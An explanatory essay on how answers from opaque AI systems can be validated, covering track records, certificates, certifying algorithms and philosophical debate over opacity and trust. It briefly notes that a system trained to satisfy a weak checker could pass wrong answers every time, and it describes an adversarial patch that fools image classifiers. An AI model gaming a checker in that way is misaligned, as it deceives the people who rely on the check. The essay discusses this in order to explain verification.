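# Checking the answers of AI systems that nobody understands, and stating how far to trust them

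## The problem: answers from systems that nobody can follow

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions in mathematics, physics, medicine and engineering that the people asking could not have answered themselves. Most of these systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic that use adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. An engineer can print out every weight, but according to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022), nobody can in general work out from them the rules by which the network turns an input into an output. An *opaque system* is one whose steps from question to answer people cannot follow or survey in full.

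Opacity worries people because it is unclear how anyone can confirm a conclusion that a system reached by brute-force search over data, with no theory of the problem, or say where that conclusion stops holding. The data scientist Genevera Allen raised an early version of this concern at a scientific meeting in February 2019. Allen thought AI was reliable where people can easily check the work, as in counting craters on the moon. But the patterns that exploratory programs find in large datasets "are very hard to verify", Allen said, according to the Science News report *Why a data scientist warns against always trusting AI's scientific discoveries* (2019).

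Sometimes, though, checking is easy. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map has an inverse near a given point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse overall. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that Alpöge had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

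The mathematician Terence Tao set out the whole check two days later, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The determinant is −2 at every point. Three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so no function can recover the input from the output. A patient student can check all of this by hand. For instance, the last of the map's three formulas is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, and at the point (1, −3/2, 13/2) it gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, which matches the last coordinate of the output.

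It was harder to understand where the map came from. Tao counted 1,299 coefficients that all had to cancel, far more than anyone is free to adjust, and thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it. Van den Essen, a specialist who has studied the problem since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had done it. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, told Roytburg in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026) that one could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." It was nevertheless clear from the start that the result settles the problem in three or more dimensions and leaves it open in two.

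Most answers from opaque systems are not so obliging.

### Three things called brute force

Part of the trouble is the phrase "brute force", which people use for quite different procedures.

Some systems reach an answer by going through every case. To prove that four colors are enough for any map on which neighboring countries must differ, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem in 1977 to 1,834 graphs (networks of points and lines). A computer then spent over a month confirming that each could take four colors. Nobody can read through the result, but Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program was doing at every stage, as Duede and Davey (2024) stress in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. *The Science of Brute Force* describes a 200-terabyte proof that the whole numbers up to 7,824, but no further, can be colored red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple,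 such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one color. People understand the rules that programs like these follow, but the work is too long for anyone to read.

Fitting is a different business. Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, describe the loop. The network computes an output from an example, and a formula called the loss, L, measures how far that output lies from the right one. Each weight W then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

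W′ = W − α ∂L/∂W

Here α sets the size of the step. The loop runs over a huge set of examples, and the rule the network learns is spread across its weights. Hansen and Succi contrast this with Newton's law of gravitation, which has only one constant to determine by experiment. They measure the difference by the ratio f = D/P, the number of data points per adjustable number. A thousand measurements of apples and moons against Newton's one constant would give f = 1,000. A network with 100 billion weights and 10 billion examples would have f = 0.1, and with more weights than examples, it might reproduce every example and still get the next case wrong. Physicists also know from later theories that Newton's law fails in very strong gravity and at quantum scales, whereas a set of fitted weights comes with no statement of where it fails.

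The remaining procedure is guess and check, which means generating many candidates and keeping the ones that pass a test. Duede and Davey recount a search for *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of points, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three distinct points add up to a point whose coordinates are all divisible by 3. A language model wrote short programs for building such sets, an evaluation program scored the results, and the model then received earlier programs to build on in the next round. In eight dimensions, the search found a set of 512 points, where the previous best was 496. Although the guesses came from an opaque system, the test was transparent, and mathematicians confirmed the 512 points for themselves.

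A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, combines fitting with guess and check. Training first fits its weights to a vast body of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and an automatic check rewards the successful ones, which shifts the weights again. The AI researcher Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier it is to verify the results of a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* reports Tao's term for the outcome, which allows for improvised methods that still succeed, especially when strict tests filter out the failures.

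Current models also write step-by-step arguments, which "brute force" describes poorly. In work that began in August 2026, Claude wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The proof follows Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's argument. According to Anthropic (2026), it is about 13 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take about five months.

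Andrews, a critic of the idea of theory-free science, argues that where machine learning succeeds in research, theory has come in through how people framed the problem, chose the data, and designed, trained and evaluated the model. So "no theory of the problem" is not quite right either. Because people made those choices, they can state them, and this helps show where the model may be unreliable. For example, someone who trained a network on chest X-rays of adults knows at least to distrust it on X-rays of children.

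### The problem, the answer and the system

People who complain that they do not understand an AI result may mean any of three things. They may not understand the problem, and so not know what would count as solving it. They may not understand the answer, and so not see why it is right. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it. Buzzard can tell without a calculator that 131 × 137 is not four million, because two odd numbers cannot have an even product. Or they may not understand the system, and so not know how it got from the question to the answer.

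Someone can lack any one of these and have the others. By September 2026 van den Essen understood the problem and the answer. Starting from the polynomial x + x²y + x³z and making the simplest choice at every step, van den Essen rebuilt what is essentially Alpöge's map with elementary algebra. Tao had already traced the three colliding inputs to the familiar fact that a typical cubic splits into three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear factor times a quadratic. Neither account explains how Claude found the map. Appel and Haken knew their problem and their program thoroughly, but 1,834 separate confirmations hardly amount to a reason why four colors are enough. A programmer may follow every step by which a billing program arrives at 42, and see why the formula gives 42, without knowing what the formula is for.

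That last gap makes checking hopeless. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone retells Douglas Adams's joke about a supercomputer that spends seven and a half million years on the ultimate question and answers 42, dismaying its builders, who never knew what the question was. The other gaps are less serious. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the physical system under study, and argues that people may establish trust in a method without understanding how it works. David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist, told Malone that reproducible results matter more than *interpretability*, the term for methods of finding out what computation inside a model produces its output.

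### Checking an answer and trusting a source

People can support an answer by checking it directly or by gathering evidence about where it came from. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If the genius has been right often enough, other people have good reason to believe the next answer. They are relying on a *track record*, the measured rate of right and wrong answers on past cases, without having seen any of the mathematics. Philosophers disagree about whether this validates the answer.

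Duede and Davey transfer the case to a machine. Suppose a neural network sorts graphs by whether they can be colored with four colors, has never yet made a mistake, and now classifies all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's graphs as four-colorable. That is strong evidence, but all of it concerns the network's reliability. Now suppose the network also prints a coloring for each graph. Anyone can check whether the two ends of each line differ in color, so the network's past record no longer matters. The coloring is a *certificate*, extra data that comes with an answer and lets a simple checker confirm it.

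Cook says in *Automation and Validation* that AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided there is a way to identify the other 10%. If users know only the system's track record, each of a hundred answers carries the same one-in-ten risk of being wrong. A dependable check would let them use the ninety correct answers and discard the other ten.

How someone found an answer does not determine how others can check it. Philosophers of science have long separated discovery from justification, and Duede applies the distinction to neural networks. In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. That convinced them that a connection existed and pointed them to the measurements that mattered. They then formulated a theorem and proved it. The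 network's success rate was a good reason to look for a theorem, but it would not have been enough to establish one.

The same holds on a much smaller scale. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest from around 1960 that allowed five minutes to factor 8,051. This can be done slowly by trying divisors up to about 90, or quickly by noticing that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. A neural network might produce 83 and 97 for no reason that anyone can discover. However the factors were found, multiplying them checks the answer: 83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051.

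This arithmetic example introduces the basic vocabulary of checking. The *specification* is the exact statement of what an answer must satisfy, here two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Without "greater than 1", the useless answer 1 × 8,051 would pass. The *checker* is the procedure, program or person that accepts or rejects the answer. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, known by some means other than the system under test, such as the contest setter's answer sheet. Multiplication is such a good checker because it works without the answer sheet.

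A checker has *soundness* if it does not accept false answers, or does so only with a known small probability. It has *completeness* if it accepts true answers that come with proper support. Multiplication has both. Casting out nines, an old shortcut that compares only the remainders after division by 9, is complete but accepts some false answers. It accepts the true claim that 83 × 97 = 8,051, because 83 leaves 2, 97 leaves 7, and 2 × 7 is 14, which leaves 5, as does 8,051. It also accepts the false claim that 83 × 88 = 8,051, because 88 leaves 7 too, although the product is actually 7,304. If the two factors are random, 6 of the 81 possible pairs of remainders pass, or about 7%. That figure covers random mistakes only, and a system trained to satisfy the shortcut could get a wrong answer past it every time. A checker can also be too strict. One that multiplies correctly but rejects any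 factor missing from a printed list of primes below 90 never accepts a false pair, but it rejects the correct pair 83 and 97 because 97 is not on the list.

Cook (2024) observes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that it is typically easier to prove that a solution exists than that none does. For example, confirming by trial division that 8,053 is prime takes 24 divisions, one for each prime up to 89, while checking a factorization of the nearby number 8,051 takes a single multiplication.

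### Four kinds of answer

How people can use an unexplained answer depends on the kind of support available for it, and it makes sense to try for the strongest kind first. Extra work can sometimes make stronger support available, as the printed colorings did for the graphs. Wei's example is computer code, which is tedious to check by reading but quick to check once somebody has written a good set of tests.

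Answers that can come with a certificate or a proof are the easiest to check. A completed sudoku is an everyday example. Solving it may take all evening, but anyone can confirm the solution in a minute or two by checking the rows, columns and boxes, without knowing how the solver found it.

Other answers are claims about the world that an experiment can test. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to suggest but years to test on enough people. Even then, the result is about the people in the trial, and someone has to argue that it applies to everyone else.

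Many answers allow neither, at least not in time to be useful, but belong to a class of repeated cases with known outcomes. For example, nobody can check in the morning whether it will rain in the afternoon, but forecasters have made thousands of such predictions and can count how often they were right. That record supports today's forecast to the extent that today resembles the days those predictions covered.

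The remaining cases are single answers with no ground truth available. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to quit their job and move to another city, and follows its advice to go. Nobody can observe how their life would have gone if they had stayed, or count how the same choice turned out across many identical lives. Any support for the advice must come indirectly, from how sure the system is, from what other people or systems make of its reasons, or from examining the inside of the model.

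## What counts as having validated an answer

None of these kinds of support requires anyone to know how the system reached its answer. Some philosophers consider this a serious gap, at least when nobody can check the answer directly. Others think people have always managed without such knowledge and have no reason to insist on it now. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, first over a computer proof in mathematics, then over computer simulations, and now over neural networks.

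### What makes a process opaque

Most of this literature uses a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in the 2000s, when writing about simulations. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. Sometimes the person can fix this by learning more. When no amount of learning would help, because the process exceeds human abilities, Humphreys called it essentially opaque. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) describes opacity in practical terms, as lacking a way to go through the steps before a decision is due. Opacity then depends partly on how much work the checking would take and what the answer is worth. Other people's minds are often opaque in the same sense.

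*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) makes the definition more exact. It treats a computation as a justification, an argument that leads by steps to a result. The computation is opaque to someone who does not have access to all the steps and cannot survey them, which means checking each one against the rules in a finite time. A programmer who knows a computer's circuits and writes a program to print "hello world" can justify every step. Longer computations soon have too many steps for a person to check. A language model with 100 billion weights may do about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word it writes. Checking one per second would take over 6,000 years.

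Even then, the checker would have confirmed only the arithmetic. Each valid step in a proof preserves truth, so someone who checks them all has established the conclusion. But a correct multiplication inside a network that reads chest X-rays is no reason to think the patient has pneumonia. The definition therefore suits a simulation of known equations better than a network with fitted weights.

### The four-color dispute

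The idea of surveying comes from mathematics. Appel and Haken announced their computer proof of the four-color theorem in 1976, and three years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had surveyed it. He thought that people who accepted the result were relying on a well-run experiment with a machine, so either the theorem still lacked a proof or mathematicians had changed what they meant by "proof". He compared them to a community that has a brilliant mathematician named Simon and comes to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument.

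Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying an argument is how people find out whether it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On that view, Appel and Haken used a new way of checking but kept the old idea of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had long relied on calculations, which meant assuming that whoever did them made no mistakes.

Surveying a proof is a good check, but the history of the four colour theorem supports the critics by showing that people can get it wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any mathematician could read from start to finish, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake in it.

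Still, Tymoczko was right that anyone who accepts Appel and Haken's result depends on a machine having worked properly. Duede and Davey think this dependence is compatible with full mathematical knowledge, because the program only repeats steps that people could take themselves. They don't think a neural network's verdict alone provides such knowledge, so they want a proof checker that applies ordinary human standards to whatever the network produces.

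### The case for understanding

People have often used things before knowing why they worked. Aspirin dates from 1897. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, although John Vane had found a large part of it in 1971. Zittrain calls this gap *intellectual debt*, in which people benefit from an answer now and put off working out why it is right.

Such a debt can be well worth taking on, as with a life-saving drug whose mechanism is unknown. But when conditions change, people without a theory have less warning that an answer is about to stop working. Debts can also interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon asking $1.7 million and $2.1 million for a used book about flies. Every day, seller A set its price at 99.83% of seller B's, and seller B set its price at 127.059% of seller A's. Each round multiplied the price by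 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.268, so a $50 book would pass $1.7 million in 44 rounds. Eisen could work this out because both rules were simple. This would be much harder with two neural networks setting prices in response to each other.

Another reason for physicists to prefer theories they understand is that such theories tend to leave less room for fudging. Hansen and Succi retell a story in which Freeman Dyson took a new theory of subatomic particles to Enrico Fermi, who asked how many adjustable numbers it had. Dyson said five. Fermi replied that, according to John von Neumann, four were enough to fit an elephant, and a fifth would make it wiggle its trunk. Newton's law of gravitation, by contrast, has a single constant. When Urbain Le Verrier found in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the law allowed, nobody could remove the discrepancy by adjusting that constant,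 as they might have with enough adjustable numbers.

We can't always tell from a good theory where it will fail. Astronomers puzzled for half a century over why Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's law of gravity, until Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy and made it possible to work out where else the law would fail. Understanding can also be wrong from the start. Hansen and colleagues published a theory of how two fluids flow through porous material, and it took computations to reveal that they had left out a crucial quantity.

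The philosopher Emily Sullivan asks for less than a theory of the whole system. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains her view with factorials. A computer can be programmed in different ways to work out 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and a scientist who needs the number has no reason to care which one it uses. The scientist should worry about *link uncertainty*, which is doubt about whether the connections a model makes between inputs and outputs hold in the world. Evidence can reduce this doubt. For instance, dermatologists already have good evidence that the look of a mole can be a sign of skin cancer, so a network that sorts photographs of moles starts from a well-supported link, even if its calculations are hard to understand.

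Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, set a stricter standard. They describe a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is reliable and the doctor forms a true belief. But such systems can malfunction, the doctor cannot check this particular output, and a mistake would be grave. They argue that the doctor is therefore lucky to be right, and that luck is incompatible with knowledge. In the usual illustration, someone who happens to glance at a stopped clock when it shows the right time has a true belief but hardly knows the time. Schmidt and colleagues support the argument with a *safety condition*, which says that people know something only if their belief could not easily have been false. From the doctor's standpoint, the belief could easily have been false, despite good evidence that the system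 usually works.

### The case for reliability

Durán and Formanek think it is pointless to demand a survey that nobody can carry out. They propose *computational reliabilism* instead, which they adapt from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. They argue that people have good reason to believe a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true results rather than false ones. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine, tomorrow's is more likely to be good than if today's was a fluke from a bad machine. People can judge whether the machine is reliable without taking it apart.

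Someone checking whether a simulation is reliable would start with verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking whether those equations match the world. A simulation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a program might perfectly solve a weather model that leaves out the oceans.

Where measurements are scarce, researchers can use *robustness analysis*, which means building models that differ in structure and checking whether they agree. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented whole populations and the travel between them. Agreement between models this different is some evidence that neither result is due only to how its model was designed. But the researchers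 gave both models the same starting conditions, so comparing the results could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

A history of successes and failures with similar methods also counts, as does the knowledge of the experts who built the simulation, though Durán and Formanek consider expertise rather weak by itself. They offer no way to measure how much reliability each source adds. They also require the sources themselves to be reliable, since a simulation that needs random numbers is no better than the program that generates them. They admit they cannot say where this chain of checks ends.

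Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and sorts the evidence, which Durán calls *reliability indicators*, into three types:

- technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and tests on unfamiliar cases;
- scientific practice, meaning how well the system incorporates established concepts, theories and expert knowledge;
- social scrutiny, in which other researchers debate, replicate and test the results.

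A notorious face classifier shows why Durán wants more than the first. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on over 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. Its AUC, the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen criminal as more likely to be a criminal than a randomly chosen non-criminal, was 0.954. Guessing would give 0.5. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, it did no better than chance, which suggests that the original labels did match some pattern in the photographs.

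Durán denies that this is a reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any established knowledge about either. In Sullivan's terms, the link was unsupported. Critics also suggested that the network might have been detecting slight smiles, in which case the high score reflected how people had posed for the photographs more than it reflected criminality.

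The verdict on Wu and Zhang seems right, but it changes what reliabilism is. Under Durán's full standard, nobody has to understand the network, but somebody has to understand the subject well enough to see whether an output makes sense.

### Medicines and leads

The ethicist Alex London defended opaque systems in 2019 by comparing them with ordinary medicine. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, he argued that doctors used aspirin and lithium for years without knowing how they worked, while treatments with an impressive theory behind them turned out to be useless. London thinks careful trials are often a better guide to whether a treatment works than theories about how it works. The package insert for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, still says that its mechanism is unknown.

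The comparison shows that people can have good reason to use something they do not understand, but it is less convincing as a defense of any particular AI system. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports the objection that the results of drug trials often carry over to ordinary use, whereas a machine-learning model may do badly at another hospital in the same city. A lithium tablet is the same in both hospitals, but a model's output can depend on the scanners, record-keeping and mix of patients, which may differ. Besides, doctors expect a drug to work in the next patient partly because of what they know about human bodies, so applying a trial's results relies on some understanding even when nobody knows how the drug works.

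Duede avoids the problem by separating discovery from justification. Besides the knot theorem, Duede describes a study in which researchers trained a network to predict which five-kilometer blocks of ground would have aftershocks following a large earthquake. The network scored an AUC of 0.85, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities missing from the theory accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists can now judge a theory that includes those quantities on its physics and its own predictions, without relying on the network. Kaiser and colleagues observe that scientists, likewise, aren't expected to submit brain scans along with their theories.

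Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when the output is itself the finding. A wrong output used as a lead mostly wastes researchers' time, but a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient. Duede goes too far, though, in suggesting that only transparency could justify an output that serves as a finding. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was a finding, and anyone could check it by hand.

### Who answers for the tool?

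Modern science depends on large groups whose members cannot check most of one another's work, so they have to trust their colleagues. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that opaque AI undermines this trust. Trusting is more than relying, because a person can betray someone, while a tool such as a climbing rope can only fail. Traditionally, a scientist who did not understand an instrument could trust somebody who did, much as people crossing a bridge trust its engineers, but with an essentially opaque system nobody has that understanding.

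Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use these systems, but objects that their account explains reliance and leaves out responsibility. For example, an image classifier may reflect choices about which mistakes are worse, and Koskinen thinks nobody can take informed responsibility for choices that nobody can see.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for a system without understanding every inner step, by designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Parents, for example, are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, even though they don't know what went on in the child's brain. Researchers' minds are also opaque, even to the researchers themselves, so requiring full understanding would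 rule out trusting any scientist.

The parents are a weak example because, although they may have to pay for a window their child breaks, that does not put them in a position to vouch for what the child says about dinosaurs. Koskinen made a similar distinction in a 2024 response, arguing that developers can be morally and legally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed responsibility for its results. Koskinen added that scientists can publicly give others what they need to judge a conclusion.

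The point about researchers' minds is harder to answer. In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters considers a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The doctor can point to the plaques, describe years of training and cite an excellent record, but cannot prove that the plaques prompted the diagnosis. Colleagues accept it anyway. Peters thinks developers can offer comparable reasons for an opaque system, using tools that estimate which parts of an image affected the output. Because these tools are fallible, he also wants accuracy, expert validation, collaboration with scientists and continued monitoring, and proposes that trust come in degrees.

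*Of opaque oracles* uses the protein-structure system AlphaFold2 to argue that scientists need good empirical evidence that a system is reliable in a given setting, and trustworthy people who did the testing properly. That answers much of Koskinen's worry, because the testers understand their tests and can take responsibility for them. They can measure how often a classifier misses tumors and how often it raises false alarms, which reveals some of the hidden choices. But they can measure only the kinds of mistake they thought to look for, and someone who understood the classifier might have thought of others.

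### Which cases does the figure cover?

Reliabilism has an old difficulty, the *generality problem*. Every answer belongs to many classes of cases, and the system may be reliable in some and unreliable in others, so it is unclear which class should count.

Suppose a system has read 1,000 scans and got 952 right, or about 95%. It got 882 of the 900 scans from a new scanner right (98%), but only 70 of the 100 from an old scanner (70%). For a patient scanned on the old scanner, 70% is the better estimate of the system's accuracy. But suppose the patient is also over 80, and only four of the old scans came from people that age, all of which the system read correctly. Four scans are too few to show that it is always right for such patients. If we narrow the group to this patient alone, there are no past results to go on.

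Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. They do not say what makes situations similar. Durán recognizes that reliability may be local, but that does not tell anyone in advance where a system will stop being reliable. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its output matched the judgment of local doctors. Those doctors could have been wrong, though a hospital would want to know why they disagreed with it.

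People usually find the boundary by knowing something about the subject. Durán discusses a model that predicted the risks facing pneumonia patients and rated those with asthma as low risk. The predictions were accurate because hospitals had given asthma patients more intensive care, but they would have been dangerously wrong for asthma patients whom a hospital sent home on the model's advice. No accuracy score would have revealed this, but a doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthma could spot it immediately, without knowing the model's weights. *Beyond Automation* frames the doctor's question as whether a probability can reasonably count as knowledge for a particular decision, in a particular patient, under particular conditions.

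### Thermometers and experts

The luck argument has the opposite weakness, since it may rule out too much. Most people who use a digital thermometer don't know how it works, and it might be broken, but it would be odd to say they never know someone's temperature.

Schmidt and colleagues can answer that their argument needs high stakes and a user who cannot check the output, as well as opacity. Someone who doubts a thermometer can try another one or check that it reads 0°C in melting ice. But a doctor who orders a blood test often cannot check the result personally, even though the laboratory's analyzer may malfunction and the patient's life may depend on the result. The same is true of a pathologist's report. If the doctor knows nothing in these cases, very little medical knowledge is left. If the laboratory's daily quality checks are enough to keep the doctor from being right only by luck,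 similar checks on an AI system might do the same for its user.

Laboratories know from long experience how analyzers go wrong, and they design their checks accordingly, but neural networks can fail in ways that nobody expects. Koskinen describes a small printed patch that looks to people like a psychedelic jumble of colors but makes image classifiers report a toaster when it is placed next to almost anything. Researchers designed the patch to cause failures, so it does not show how often they happen by accident. It does show that an image that looks ordinary to a person can be very close to one that the classifier gets absurdly wrong. A doctor who cannot tell how close a system is to such a failure has reason to worry that its success depends on luck, even if its track record is excellent.

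The two sides are also partly arguing about different questions. Schmidt and colleagues ask whether the doctor *knows* that the prediction is true, while reliabilists ask whether the doctor has good reason to believe it. A person can have good reason to believe something without knowing that it is true. For example, the owner of one lottery ticket in a million has excellent reason to believe that it will lose, but many philosophers would deny that the owner knows this before the draw. A doctor might similarly have good reason to believe a prediction without knowing that it is true, and still be right to act on it.

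### What each side asks for

A hospital that took the demand for understanding seriously would want a system to give reasons that its doctors could weigh. *Critical Engagement* recommends that doctors treat models rather like human colleagues, by assessing their reasons and revising their own judgments in light of them. If a system gave no usable reasons, the doctors could still order a further test because of its prediction, but would not choose a treatment on the prediction alone.

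A hospital that followed the reliabilists would keep a record of how the system performed on its own patients, who ran the tests, where the system failed and when someone last checked it. If the record were good enough, a doctor could act on a prediction that nobody could explain.

Both policies have drawbacks. Suppose an opaque system is right for 950 of 1,000 patients and an explainable one for 900. Insisting on explanations then means 50 fewer correct answers, unless doctors use the explanations to catch at least that many mistakes. Peters points out that this loss is often unnecessary, because simple, transparent models frequently do as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized measurements. It would be sensible to try a simple model first.

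The two sides still agree on a good deal. Durán and Koskinen both reject the idea that a high accuracy score is enough. Almost everyone wants competent people to have tested the system, and wants to know which cases they tested. Opacity matters much less when there is another way to check the answer. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* recommends that astronomers trust opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks, and says there is little need for explainable models there.

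## Answers that come with a certificate

The best independent check is often one the system supplies with its answer. Suppose a host wants to put 200 guests in two rooms so that no feuding guests share a room. There are 2²⁰⁰ ways to assign the rooms, far too many to try. An opaque system replies that no arrangement works and lists five guests: Ann, Bob, Cal, Dee and Eve. Each is feuding with the next, and Eve is feuding with Ann. Whichever room Ann goes in, Bob must go in the other, Cal in Ann's and Dee in the other, so Eve would have to share a room with Ann. The host can confirm the system's answer by looking up these five feuds.

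Checking is cheap here because the host only has to look at one small piece of evidence, while the system had to find it. For many practical problems, such as timetabling and packing trucks, computer scientists know a quick way to check a proposed solution but no quick way to find one. Most of them believe that no quick way exists for the hardest of these problems, though nobody has proved it. (This is the question of whether P equals NP.)

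*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the general form of the idea. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y. A *certifying algorithm* also returns a *witness* w, the paper's term for a certificate. A separate checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is a correct output for x. For the host, x is the guest list with its feuds, y is "impossible" and w is the ring of five names. If an arrangement had existed, w would have been that arrangement.

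The host only needs to see that a ring with an odd number of people rules out any arrangement. They don't need to know how the system found the ring, or that every impossible guest list contains such a ring. McConnell and colleagues insist that the checker must be simple and that it must be easy to see why w proves y. Mehlhorn, in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, adds that the owner of a program may keep it secret and publish only the checker.

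A rejection is harder to interpret, because the user can't tell whether the answer is wrong or only the certificate. If the system had listed a ring of only four names, the ring would have proved nothing, but "impossible" might still have been the right answer.

### The LEDA library

Kurt Mehlhorn took up certificates because of a bug. In 1989 he and Stefan Näher began work on LEDA, a library of programs for problems about graphs and geometry. In 1991 they added a program that decided whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. According to *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011), a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph in 1993 that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. They took days to find the bug, but the drawing showed immediately that the answer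 was wrong.

Mehlhorn and Näher decided that a yes or no was not enough. Kazimierz Kuratowski had proved in 1930 that every non-planar graph contains one of two patterns, possibly with extra points along its lines. The patterns are five points that all connect to one another, and three points that each connect to the same three other points. The new program therefore produced either a layout of the graph without crossings or one of Kuratowski's patterns. To check a "no", users only need to understand that nobody can draw these patterns without a crossing.

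Around 1995 the LEDA team began rewriting the whole library so that its programs would return certificates with their answers. By 2010, users had found no errors in its graph programs for several years despite heavy use, as Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow report in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019). The certificates may not fully explain this record, since rewriting the programs may have removed some bugs by itself.

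One of the checkers also had a flaw. Its program could, for example, arrange as many dates as possible for the clients of a dating service, given a list of acceptable pairs. If every acceptable pair includes either Ana or Ben, no schedule can contain more than two dates, so a schedule with two is the best possible. The program's certificates extend this kind of argument. The checker fits on one page, compared with 15 for the description of the program. But when Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, tried to prove the checker correct, they discovered that it never made sure the dates came from the list, so it could have approved dates between people who had never agreed to meet.

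A single page is short enough to verify. Abdulaziz and colleagues recall that the team also considered verifying the matching program itself, but estimated that doing so would take several person-years.

### Proving that a plan is the best

Certificates can also show that nothing better exists. Suppose a workshop makes two products, in amounts x and y, and wants the largest possible profit, 3x + 2y. Neither amount can be negative, and there are three limits:

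- x + y ≤ 4
- x + 3y ≤ 6
- x ≤ 3

A system recommends x = 3 and y = 1. This plan is within the limits, because 3 + 1 = 4, 3 + 3 = 6 and x is exactly 3. Its profit is 9 + 2 = 11. But there are infinitely many other plans, and one of them might be better.

The system therefore supplies the multipliers 2, 0 and 1, one for each limit. Twice the first limit is 2x + 2y ≤ 8. Adding the third limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. The left side is the profit, so no permitted plan can earn more than 11, and the recommended plan is the best.

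Problems like this, in which the goal and the limits involve only sums of multiples of the unknowns, belong to *linear programming*. A theorem called duality guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is a best plan. An airline's schedule may involve millions of unknowns and take hours to optimize, but checking the answer still takes only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that no multiplier is negative, because a negative multiplier would reverse the limit.

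Even a poor certificate can be useful. Multiplying the first limit by 3 gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and since y can't be negative, the profit can't exceed 12. Someone with only this certificate would know that the recommended plan's profit was within 1 of the best possible.

### Checking with random tests

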